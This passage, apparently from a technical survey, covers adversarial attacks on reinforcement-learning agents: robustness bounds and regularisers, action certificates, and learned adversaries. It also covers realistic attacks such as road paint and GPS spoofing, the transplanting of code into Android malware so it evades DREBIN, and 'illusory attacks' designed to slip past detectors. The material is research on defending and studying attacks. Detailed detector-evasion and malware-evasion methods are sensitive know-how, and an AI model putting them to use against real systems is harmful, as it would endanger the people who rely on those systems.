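Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much value an attack can destroy. It uses the *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 are at a distance of 0.01 from 0.89, 0.06 and 0.05. If V is the policy's value without an attack, then

$$\max_s \left[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

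Here R_max is the largest absolute reward. A policy whose action probabilities barely change within the perturbation set can lose only a little reward.

The bound depends on α, which is very large. At γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below 200/19,802, or about 0.01, in every state. If rewards are never negative, this threshold halves to about 0.005.

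Few trained policies are likely to meet this condition. For a robot controller that samples its action from a normal distribution, shifting the mean by a fortieth of a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.01. For a DQN, which always takes its top action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if the adversary can change the action in even one state. The theorem is more useful as a hint about what to train for than as a guarantee about any particular agent.

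### From the bound to a training penalty

The hint is to penalise a policy during training for changing its actions within the perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues worked this out for three algorithms. The clearest case is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm whose policies for robots output the mean μ(s) of a bell curve over actions, with a spread Σ that does not depend on the state. The derivation takes three steps:

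1. Total variation distance is awkward to compute, so they replace it with a larger quantity, √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another measure of how far two distributions differ.
2. For two bell curves with the same spread, this divergence depends only on the distance between their means.
3. The bound involves the worst state of all, which training cannot find, so they sum over the states that the agent actually visits.

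The result is a *regulariser*, a term added to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

A weight κ sets how much this term counts against reward. The guarantee is lost in the third step, because the sum over visited states can be low even if the change is large in some state the agent never met in training.

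For a DQN, the penalty grows when some observation in B(s) brings another action's Q-value close to, or above, that of the action the network prefers on the true observation. This resembles training a classifier to keep the same label when its input is perturbed.

The maximum inside the sum is difficult to compute. Ordinary gradient ascent fails if it starts at ŝ = s, because the penalty is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. One remedy is to add random noise to the search, which lets it leave that point, but it may still miss the worst observation. The other is to calculate an upper limit on how far any observation in the ball could move the output. If a unit in the network computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range for the final output. Zhang and colleagues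 used a tighter and somewhat slower version of this idea, called *convex relaxation*. Minimising the upper limit is guaranteed to limit the true maximum too, though the upper limit may be much higher than the true maximum.

### What the penalty achieved

The main tests used Atari games and simulated robots, whose observations are lists of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The simplest alternative was naive adversarial training, in which the agent learns from attacked observations but the algorithm stays the same. These agents faced attacks on half their training steps. Each entry below gives the average reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest attack tested.

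| Task and algorithm | ε | Plain | Naive adversarial training | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| Pong, DQN | 1/255 | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 1/255 | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 30 → 30 |
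| BankHeist, DQN | 1/255 | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The regularised robot agents used the noisy search, and the regularised Atari agents used convex relaxation. With ε = 1/255, a single brightness step, an attacker made a plain DQN that had won every point of Pong lose every point, but had no effect on the regularised agent's score. On Humanoid, regularisation reduced the reward lost under attack from 83% to 8%. The result was weaker on Hopper, where the regularised agent still lost 60%.

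Naive adversarial training was worse than no defence in every row, and on the robots it prevented the agent from learning the task. A classifier trained on perturbed images still receives the correct label for each one, but a policy collects its own training data, so when an attack makes it fall over immediately, that data contains little besides falls.

The choice of attack had a large effect on these figures. Before 2020, a common attack used the victim's own value estimates to choose the perturbation. Against PPO, it looked for the observation with the lowest estimated value, but the action the victim takes in response may still be good in its true state. Zhang and colleagues devised two alternatives. One finds the observation that changes the victim's action most. The other, called *Robust Sarsa*, first learns the value of each action from the victim's behaviour, then looks for an observation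 that leads the victim to take a bad one. The regularised Hopper agent scored 3,666 under the older attack and seemed immune, but Robust Sarsa reduced its score to 1,403.

### What a certificate guarantees

The ranges from convex relaxation can also prove that no observation in B(s) can change a DQN's action in state s. This proof, called an *action certificate*, holds when the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action. During testing, all the actions of the regularised Pong and Freeway agents had a certificate, as did 98% of the actions in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner.

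If every action in an episode has a certificate, no attacker within the budget can change the total reward of that episode. This guarantee covers only the starting conditions that Zhang and colleagues ran, because a game that begins at random has too many possible starts to check. Certificates also cover only whether an attack can change the action, so a policy that always moves the paddle down would have every action certified regardless of how badly it plays.

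A missing certificate is harder to interpret. A second regularised Pong agent, trained with a gradient-based search instead of convex relaxation, also scored 21 under attack, but none of its actions had a certificate. Either the attack was too weak to find a harmful observation or the calculated ranges were too wide to rule one out.

Once some actions lack certificates, the total reward becomes very hard to guarantee. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible courses of play, and each may lead to states that also need checking. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an estimate that needs only one course of play per start. At each step, it uses the action the policy ranks lowest among all those a perturbation might induce. The estimate can be too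 low, because some of these actions may be ones that no perturbation would actually cause, or too high, because the action that looks worst now may not do the most harm later.

They also use the ranges in training. Their method penalises overlap between the range of the chosen action's value and the ranges of the others, and weights each overlap by how much the two actions differ in value. Switching between two equally good actions therefore incurs no penalty, whereas the earlier method for DQN penalised every change of action. They report that their agents took 2 to 10 times less computation to train than the regularised agents of Zhang and colleagues.

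Another type of certificate covers the total reward directly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trace it to work from 2021 onwards on *smoothed* policies, which add random noise to each observation before acting. When the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the policy receives nearly the same mixture of inputs with or without an attack, which limits how far its expected reward can fall. The drawback is that the agent must act on noisy observations even when there is no attack.

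The budget in these certificates also has a different meaning. In the version Li and colleagues use, ε limits the combined perturbation over the whole episode. With the ℓ2 norm and 1,000 steps, an attacker who spread the budget evenly could use only ε/√1,000, about 3% of ε, at each step. A certificate for ε = 1 is therefore much weaker than one that allows the attacker the full ε at every step.

Li and colleagues extended such certificates to objectives that penalise variable rewards as well as low ones. They found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed minimum, especially for large perturbation budgets, but that too much caution lowered it again.

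### Adversaries that learn

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is a reinforcement-learning problem, so reinforcement learning can search for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a year after introducing the model. Their adversary is a second neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to fit the budget. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and PPO trains the adversary using the negative of the victim's reward. This requires running the victim many times and writing to its input, but not access to its weights.

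| Victim | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, plain PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, regularised | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, plain PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, regularised | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that earn reward by running forwards. Earlier attacks made the plain agents stop, and the learned adversary made them run backwards. It also did more damage to the regularised agents than any earlier attack, so the earlier tests had overstated those agents' robustness. The first column also shows that the regularised HalfCheetah earned only about half as much reward as the plain one when nobody attacked it.

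Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a policy may be fragile. The neural network may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, which the regulariser addresses, or the policy may be unwise for an agent that cannot trust its observations. They demonstrate the second problem with an agent that crosses a grid with traps and looks up its actions in a table, without a network. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate the same problem with a valley that has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather but the worse one in fog.

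To produce policies that choose the wide bridge, Zhang and colleagues trained the victim and the adversary in turns, holding one fixed while the other learned. They also gave the victim a recurrent network so that it could remember past observations. Against a fixed adversary, the victim has partial information, and these observations help it work out the true state. On the grid, a controller with only eight memory states almost cancelled the adversary's effect.

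For the robots, the best results came from combining alternating training, memory and the regulariser. Agents trained this way scored 5,359 on Ant without an attack and 3,765 under the worst of hundreds of adversaries. On HalfCheetah they scored 6,157 and 4,806. Memory alone did not help, as a recurrent agent with ordinary training fell to −513 on Ant under attack. Alternating training without memory or the regulariser reached only 33. Each score is for the median of 21 agents trained with that method, because results vary widely between training runs.

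### Training since 2025

Nakanishi and colleagues point out that alternating training doubles the number of steps the agents must take in the environment, because victim and adversary each need their own. It has also depended on algorithms that discard old data, since the adversary must learn from the victim's current behavior. Their alternative does not train a separate adversary. Because the adversary gains exactly what the victim loses, an estimate of the victim's value under the worst attack also gives the adversary's value. The victim can learn this estimate from stored experience, and the attack can be derived from it. To make the calculation tractable, they replace the hard limit on the adversary's choices with a penalty for concentrating too heavily on particular perturbations.

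*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) examines whether robustness comes from training. It starts from an existing defence in which the agent keeps a list of all the true states that fit its observations and actions so far, then takes the action whose lowest Q-value across that list is highest. The defence uses this worst-case rule both in learning and in choosing actions after training. Testing the two uses separately showed that most of the protection came from using the rule after training. Agents that gathered their training data under attack, but learned and acted in the ordinary way, did about as badly under attack as agents with no defence.

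On a small map with continuous positions, learned adversaries cut the plain agent's average reward from 4.1 to −18.1. Under attack, the agent with the worst-case rule still averaged 1.3, and the agent with only the adversarial training data averaged −14.1. When the worst-case rule ignored history and considered every state within ε of the current observation, the average was −28.2, so the rule's benefit depended on memory, as it did in the ring of three states.

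The same rule performed very badly on a 5 × 5 grid where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by a whole cell. Without any attack, the plain agent averaged 7.4 and the cautious one averaged −687, because in 70% of episodes it avoided walking past a possible bomb until it reached the 1,000-step limit. Under attack, the cautious agent averaged −159 when the attacker could not see its list of possible states and −435 when the attacker could. All the tests used small tasks, and in the continuous ones the agent needed an exact model of how its actions change the state.

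Another line of work adjusts the strength of the attack during training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that wrecked naive adversarial training. A perturbation that is harmless in open country may make a narrow bridge impossible to cross, and an agent that can never cross learns nothing about crossing. They therefore limit the attack by what it leaves achievable. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if, in every state and for every action, the best policy adapted to that attack can still earn

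$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable under the strongest attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach. At α = 1 it may do no harm, and at α = 0 it may do its worst.

Computing the best adapted policy is impractical for a neural network, so Schott and colleagues approximate it with a slowly updated copy of the agent. A gradient gives the direction of the perturbation. A separate network estimates the return for different perturbation sizes, and the method uses these estimates to look for the largest size that still meets the target. During training, the actual size varies randomly around this limit, so the agent sometimes faces much stronger attacks.

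Their main experiments used HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation size were robust at that size and noticeably weaker at others. Drawing the size at random during training gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agents did better than both at every size tested and kept more of their reward when there was no attack. The best value of α was 0.6, and values between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. The training still depends on a chosen norm and a maximum size, so the agent learns to withstand a particular kind of perturbation, which may or may not help against an attacker who changes the world rather than the observations.

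## What makes an observation physically unrealistic

A norm ball limits only how far an observation may move. People may call an observation attack unrealistic because it needs access no outsider would have, because the world could never produce the altered image, because this particular attacker could never arrange it, or because the images make no sense in sequence. An attack can be unrealistic in one of these ways but realistic in the others.

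### Four questions about an attack

Each question has a definition in terms of o = h(s), where h turns the true state into the policy's input.

1. *Does the attack need write access?* With write access, the attacker replaces h(s) with some other observation after the sensor has done its work, while s stays as it was.
2. *Is the observation possible?* An observation o is possible if some state s of the world satisfies h(s) = o.
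3. *Is it attainable by this attacker?* From the present state, the attacker has certain actions open to it, such as moving a paddle or parking a van. An observation is attainable if some series of those actions can lead to a state s′ with h(s′) = o.
4. *Is the sequence consistent?* A series of observations is consistent if some series of states would produce it, with h(s_t) = o_t at every step, and if each state can follow from the one before when the victim takes the action it actually took.

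Every attainable observation is possible, but there are many possible observations that an attacker cannot produce. For example, a Pong frame with the ball in the top left corner is possible, but the player on the left cannot put the ball there at will. Frames that are individually possible can also form an inconsistent sequence, such as when the ball jumps from the left edge to the right edge between consecutive frames.

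The definition of consistency should include the victim's actions because a recording would otherwise count as consistent. An attacker with write access could feed a Pong agent a recording of an old rally. Each frame would be possible and the ball would move correctly, but the agent's paddle would follow the recorded moves instead of the agent's commands.

An observation can also be possible without being *typical*, meaning similar to those the victim saw in training. A Pong agent trained only against the computer's paddle, which chases the ball, may never have seen the left paddle sit still in a corner during a rally, but any human opponent could leave it there. Training gives little assurance about how the agent will respond, and a filter that rejects impossible observations would let this one through.

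An environment attack meets the last three requirements because its observations come from a sequence of real states. Observation attacks may or may not meet them. Most papers assume write access to the observations. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary intercepts sensor data before the policy acts on it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the attacker can alter observations and explicitly leaves how the attacker gained that ability out of scope. By contrast, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) objects that the usual threat model requires real-time access to the agent. Its attacker may make only static changes that the original environment could reach.

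A noisy camera could in principle record almost any picture, though with a probability too small to matter, so whether an observation is possible is a matter of degree. Possibility is also hard to measure. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a state *valid* if some policy could reach it from the starting conditions. Nobody can list all such states for a camera-driven car, so the paper instead uses *realistic* states, which lie within a fixed distance of a valid one. That distance is hard to compute too, so the paper estimates it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and rebuilds it. The autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar frames poorly, but an unfamiliar frame can still be possible, so the estimate is closer to a measure of typicality.

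### Changes smaller than one grey level

Some perturbations are impossible because they are too small for an 8-bit image to store, whatever the image shows. An 8-bit pixel can take 256 values, from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. Rounding removes any change to a stored pixel of less than half a level, or about 0.002. Huang and colleagues halved many scores with a change of 0.001, which is 0.255 of a level. This change turns a pixel stored at level 100 into 100.255, which rounds back to 100.

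An 8-bit camera cannot output a pixel value of 100.255, so an attacker can produce that value only after the software has converted the camera's pixels to real numbers. Huang and colleagues note that their altered inputs become identical to the originals when stored as 8-bit images. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to detail below 1/255, since 8-bit storage discards it.

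A physical change of the same size would behave a little differently, because the light reaching a camera varies continuously. If a pixel's brightness corresponds to level 100.4, adding 0.255 takes it to 100.655, and the camera records 101. Over a large picture, a uniform brightening of 0.001 of the full range, or 0.255 of a level, would move about a quarter of the pixels up by a full level and leave the rest unchanged. But the camera's output would still contain only whole levels, so it could not be the image the attacker computed.

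Preprocessing could in principle turn whole-level changes in the raw frame into smaller changes at the network input. A Pong frame has 210 × 160 pixels and the network receives 84 × 84, so each new pixel averages about 4.8 old ones. Raising one old pixel by a whole level raises the average by about 0.21 of a level, or 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the software kept these averages as real numbers, an attacker could therefore produce changes close to 0.001 at the network input.

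The widely used Atari software does not keep fractional pixel levels. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* stores each frame as 8-bit integers, averages it in that format and divides by 255 only afterwards, if the user asks for it. If all the old pixels under one new pixel are at level 100, raising one of them to 101 gives an average of 100.21, which is rounded to 100. Raising three gives 100.63, which is rounded to 101. A change in the raw frame therefore either disappears or becomes a change of at least one full level. With this software, a perturbation of 0.001 has to be added after resizing. A program that converted the frame to real numbers before resizing would preserve some such changes.

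Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 1/255 for their Atari agents, which is exactly one intensity level in an 8-bit image and so survives rounding. At that size, their attack still made an ordinary DQN lose every point of Pong, so storing frames at 8-bit precision does not remove the vulnerability. The altered frames are valid image files, but Pong could not produce them, because it draws its background in a flat colour with no single-level differences between pixels.

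In research on image classifiers, the effect of rounding has varied by attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, reports that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1. The Carlini–Wagner attack finds much smaller changes, which rounding can undo, so the paper counts an attack as successful only if it still works after the image is rounded. Many later papers were less careful. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 open-source attack tools and found that rounding lowered the success rates of 14. Six of them dropped by more than 70 percentage points, and in the worst cases success fell from 100% to about 10%.

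Bu and colleagues then built an attack that searches only among whole-number pixel values, and it succeeded almost every time. So rounding mostly exposes careless measurement and offers classifiers little protection. It also does not affect printed or displayed adversarial images, because the camera rounds only after photographing the image.

### Feature space and problem space

Malware researchers face a sharper version of the same problem. A malware detector usually reads a list of a program's features instead of the program itself. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, turns each app into a long list of ones and zeros that record whether the app contains particular permissions, web addresses and components. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of all such lists the *feature space* and the set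 of actual programs the *problem space*. The function that turns a program into its list plays the same role as h.

An attacker can easily compute which entries in the list to flip, but has to deliver a program, and it may not be possible to turn the altered list back into one. Several programs can share a list, and some lists correspond to no program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

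In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) illustrate unrealistic inputs with a detector of phishing websites. One feature records whether a page uses a certain email function, so it must be 0 or 1. An attack that sets it to 0.5 produces an input that no page could have. Other inputs are unrealistic only because their values conflict with each other. For example, a page cannot have 100% empty links and also 20% links to other sites, although each value is possible by itself.

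Attacks on policies can also produce physically unrealistic observations. In their attack on a wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues could shift each of the policy's inputs separately, up to a limit. These inputs included numbers that a network extracted from the camera image. A real change to the scene would alter many of those numbers at once, in combinations that depend on the network, and some of the shifted sets of numbers may not correspond to any image.

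Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone who designs a problem-space attack should state four constraints. The last column below applies them to paint on a road that a self-driving car will use.

| Constraint | What it fixes | For a malicious app | For paint on a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes the attacker can make | Add code, but remove none | Add paint where a person can reach |
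| Preserved semantics | What must stay the same | The app still does its harm | The lane still runs where it did, so following the paint is a mistake |
| Plausibility | What an inspector would accept | The code looks ordinary | The marks look like wear or an old repair |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The filters that the change must survive | Removal of unused code | Distance, changing light, shrinking of the image |

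Meeting these constraints usually causes other changes that the attacker did not want. To insert a function call into an app, the attacker must also supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, which alters other features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the final feature list as x + δ* + η, where x is the original, δ* is the perturbation the attacker computed and η contains the *side-effect features*. Because η does not follow a gradient, it may strengthen the attack or make it fail. Paint also has side effects, since a mark designed for one view of the road will appear from every other distance and angle.

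Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects obey, because any real attack produces a list of features that fools the model. They prove the converse only under the strong extra condition that the attacker can turn every permitted change of features into a change to a real object.

A proof of safety in feature space can therefore be more informative than a successful attack there, which does not show whether any real object would have the same effect. If no observation in a set can change a policy's action, no object or opponent whose effect stays within that set can change it either. The action certificates described earlier prove this, but only for norm balls too small to include even an ordinary movement of the Pong ball.

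Pierazzi and colleagues give images as a domain where the extra condition holds, since the attacker can set every pixel independently. An attacker who uploads a photograph to a website can do this because they control the image file. They can't do it to a robot's camera, because they control objects in the scene while the robot's own hardware writes the file.

Constraints of this kind make attacks harder but have not prevented them in these domains. Pierazzi and colleagues cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, which then evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes on average. CaFA works in feature space, but it derives rules from a dataset by finding combinations of values that almost never occur together. It computes a perturbation and then adjusts the result until it breaks none of these rules.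 Earlier attacks had success rates of at most 60% under one type of learned constraint, and researchers had argued that constraints make classifiers more robust. CaFA's search method reached 87.6% under the same type of constraint. In a test with phishing pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues could also turn more of CaFA's feature lists into real pages than those from earlier techniques.

Both works deal with classifiers that label one object at a time. A policy receives a stream of observations, which gives the victim another way to detect that something is wrong.

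### How a sequence can give an attack away

Most observation attacks choose each perturbation for its effect on the victim and ignore whether the result is consistent with earlier observations. For example, if a robot observes its position and speed, an attacker who changes both freely may report a speed of zero while the reported position keeps changing. Inconsistencies are even easier to detect in frame stacks. Consecutive stacks share frames, so an attacker who perturbs each stack separately leaves the victim with mismatched copies of the same frame.

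Several detectors use this kind of evidence. One early defence, *visual foresight*, predicts the current frame from past frames and actions, then compares the action the policy would take on the predicted frame with the one it takes on the frame it received. Tekgul and Marchal found that visual foresight could restore an agent's performance under older attacks but not under their own precomputed perturbations. Their detector looks for unusual patterns in the agent's actions, and it caught all the perturbations known at the time, including theirs.

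Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked what an attacker could still do if the victim had the best possible detector. Let P be the probability distribution over everything the victim might observe and do in an episode without an attack, and let P_ν be the same distribution under attack ν. An *illusory attack* makes the victim's expected return as low as possible subject to

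$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\nu) \le k$$

(Franzmeyer and colleagues write the limit as ε. It limits how detectable the attack is and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget, so it appears here as k.)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the right quantity to limit because it bounds the performance of every detector. If a detector raises a false alarm in a fraction α of normal episodes and catches a fraction p of attacked ones, then

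$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p} \;\le\; D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\nu)$$

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, catching half of all attacks requires a divergence of at least 0.56, and catching 95% requires at least 2.77. If the divergence is zero, p must equal α, so the alarm sounds equally often with or without an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a *perfect illusory attack*.

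### A one-step example

An environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state and chooses one of two actions, then the episode ends. The reward is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, the victim always chooses correctly and earns 1.

An attacker who ignores detection shows B whenever the state is A and A whenever it is B. The victim is always wrong and earns 0, but the victim now sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third.

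To stay undetectable, the attacker must keep those proportions as they were:

| True state | What the attacker shows | Share of episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1 |

The victim sees A in one third of episodes and B in two thirds, just as it would without an attack, and its return is 1/3. No undetectable attack can lower the return further, because the attacker can show A in only a third of episodes and so cannot hide B every time it occurs. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the same probabilities but different rewards, and their return under the undetectable attack is 1/6.

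Detection also takes time. The careless attack has a divergence of (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23, per episode, and divergences add across independent episodes. By the bound above, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would need at least a dozen episodes to detect this attack 95% of the time, which is too slow if a single wrong action is disastrous.

The victim in this example never observes its reward. If it did, it could detect the attack from the fact that it earned 1 in only a third of episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim receives no separate reward signal after training. That assumption fits many deployed systems, but a robot that senses that it has fallen over has other evidence that something is wrong.

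### What the detector and ten people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The perfect illusory attack takes advantage of symmetric starting conditions:

1. The attacker shows the victim the mirror image of the true starting state. A pole that leans slightly left appears to lean slightly right.
2. The victim responds with an action, which takes effect in the real environment.
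3. The attacker feeds the false state and the same action into a simulator and shows the victim the result.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends.

The victim policy observes a pole that responds to its pushes and stays up, while the real pole falls. The observed motion obeys the real dynamics and starts from a position that actually occurs.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train illusory attacks. An attack receives a penalty whenever the observation it shows differs from what should have followed the previous one, and training adjusts the weight of the penalty to keep detectability near its limit. For comparison, the researchers used learned adversaries of the kind Zhang and colleagues introduced. The victims had a detector trained on normal episodes and tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of them. Each entry below gives the victim's average reward and,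 in brackets, how often the detector raised an alarm.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

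The two learned attacks had a budget of 0.2, with each observation scaled by its largest value. The perfect illusory attack had no such limit. On CartPole, avoiding detection barely reduced the harm to the victim. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it reduced the harm much more, though the victim still did badly under the learned illusory attack. The perfect attack was weak on Hopper, perhaps because it always uses the mirrored start instead of searching for a more harmful one. At the smaller budget of 0.05, the detector caught between 76% and 100% of the ordinary attacks.

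The figures for the learned illusory attacks measure success against one particular detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the limit on detectability for each task to that detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch some of these attacks. The perfect attack does not depend on this tuning.

Ten graduate students also watched short clips of two of the tasks and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under the ordinary learned attack and 83% under another conventional attack, compared with 32% under the illusory attack and 34% with no attack. The study shows that the ordinary attacks were obvious, but with only ten participants, who marked a third of the unattacked clips, it could easily miss a modest difference between illusory attacks and normal play. The CartPole clips also lasted only ten frames.

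A victim that keeps learning can gather evidence for much longer. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a learning agent has an "information advantage", it will detect such an attacker with high probability, even one that attacks only part of the time. The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not show how much damage the attacker can do before being detected.

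### False scenes from image generators

Each observation in the four tasks consists of at most 17 numbers. According to Sun and colleagues, illusory attacks do not scale to camera images. *CIVA* (2026), which tests attacks on agents that learn a model of their visual environment, uses a looser version as a baseline. This version penalises the attacker for moving a frame away from what a model predicted. Each frame then looks plausible given the previous one, but the distribution of whole episodes can change. The original attack is undetectable because it keeps that distribution the same.

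Sun and colleagues use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to generate entire false frames. The attacker trains the model on normal episodes so that it produces frames that could follow a given history, then steers it towards frames that lead the victim to choose bad actions. In their example, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is walking, and either of two versions of the attack makes it drive on. One version removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the frame mostly unchanged, while the other shows the car an imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing.

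These attacks cut the victims' rewards by more than half in several environments and defeated defences that had withstood norm-ball attacks. Sun and colleagues argue that those defences had looked strong because norm-ball attacks hardly change what a picture depicts. In their driving example, even a norm-ball attack with ε = 15/255 leaves the pedestrians in place. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a more recent defence, explicitly excludes attacks that change what the picture depicts from its threat model.

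The two versions are vulnerable to different checks. The imaginary journey is internally consistent but drifts from the truth, so a sensor the attacker had not compromised would expose it. Removing only the pedestrian keeps the frame closer to the truth but may clash with what the car saw a moment earlier. Both versions require the attacker to know the true state in real time and replace the victim's input, so better images have not reduced the access the attacker needs.

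### Hard cases

The table applies the questions to seven cases. "Attainable" means attainable by acting on the world, without write access.

| Case | Needs write access? | Possible? | Attainable? | Consistent? | Typical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes of 0.001 | Yes | No, they fall between grey levels | No | No | No |
| A fake second ball in Pong | Yes | No, the game has one ball | No | No | No |
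| Paint on a road | No | Yes | Yes, for anyone who can reach the road | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A GPS error of a few metres | Not if the attacker sends false radio signals | Yes | Depends on the attacker's equipment | Yes, if the error is steady | Yes |
| An opponent that lies down | No | Yes | Yes, for the opponent | Yes | No |
| A changed record of a third party's market order | Yes | Yes | No | Until later data contradict it | Yes |
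| A perfect illusory attack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The answers for the fake ball are the same as for the pixel changes, but for a different reason. Its bright pixels would survive rounding, and a person could see them at once. Only the rules of Pong make it impossible. In a game with several balls, the same patch could be part of an ordinary observation. Whether an observation is possible therefore depends on the environment as well as the image.

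GPS is the least clear case, because a receiver that is a few metres off reports a position it would correctly report a few metres away, and ordinary errors are often that large. An attacker might cause such an error by transmitting false satellite signals, which changes the sensor's reading without altering the data after it leaves the sensor. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares such interference to an attack by someone who can change observations but cannot read them. A steady error is hard to distinguish from a true position, though a sudden jump is easier to notice because the wheels would not have turned enough to explain it.

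The market order shows why "possible" and "attainable" need separate columns. A trading program receives a feed of orders from everyone in the market. A rival can add to that feed by placing its own orders, but it would have to break into the feed to falsify the record of someone else's order, even though the false record might look ordinary. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) makes the same distinction for traffic, where pedestrians and other drivers can affect a car's camera images only through their actions.

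A perfect illusory attack differs from an opponent that lies down in write access, attainability and typicality. In a perfect illusory attack, everything the victim sees is possible, consistent and typical, but the attacker must control the victim's entire input at every step. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend securing the channel between sensor and policy, because software that inspects the observations may find nothing wrong. An opponent that lies down needs no access to that channel, and securing it would not help because the sensor's readings would be accurate.

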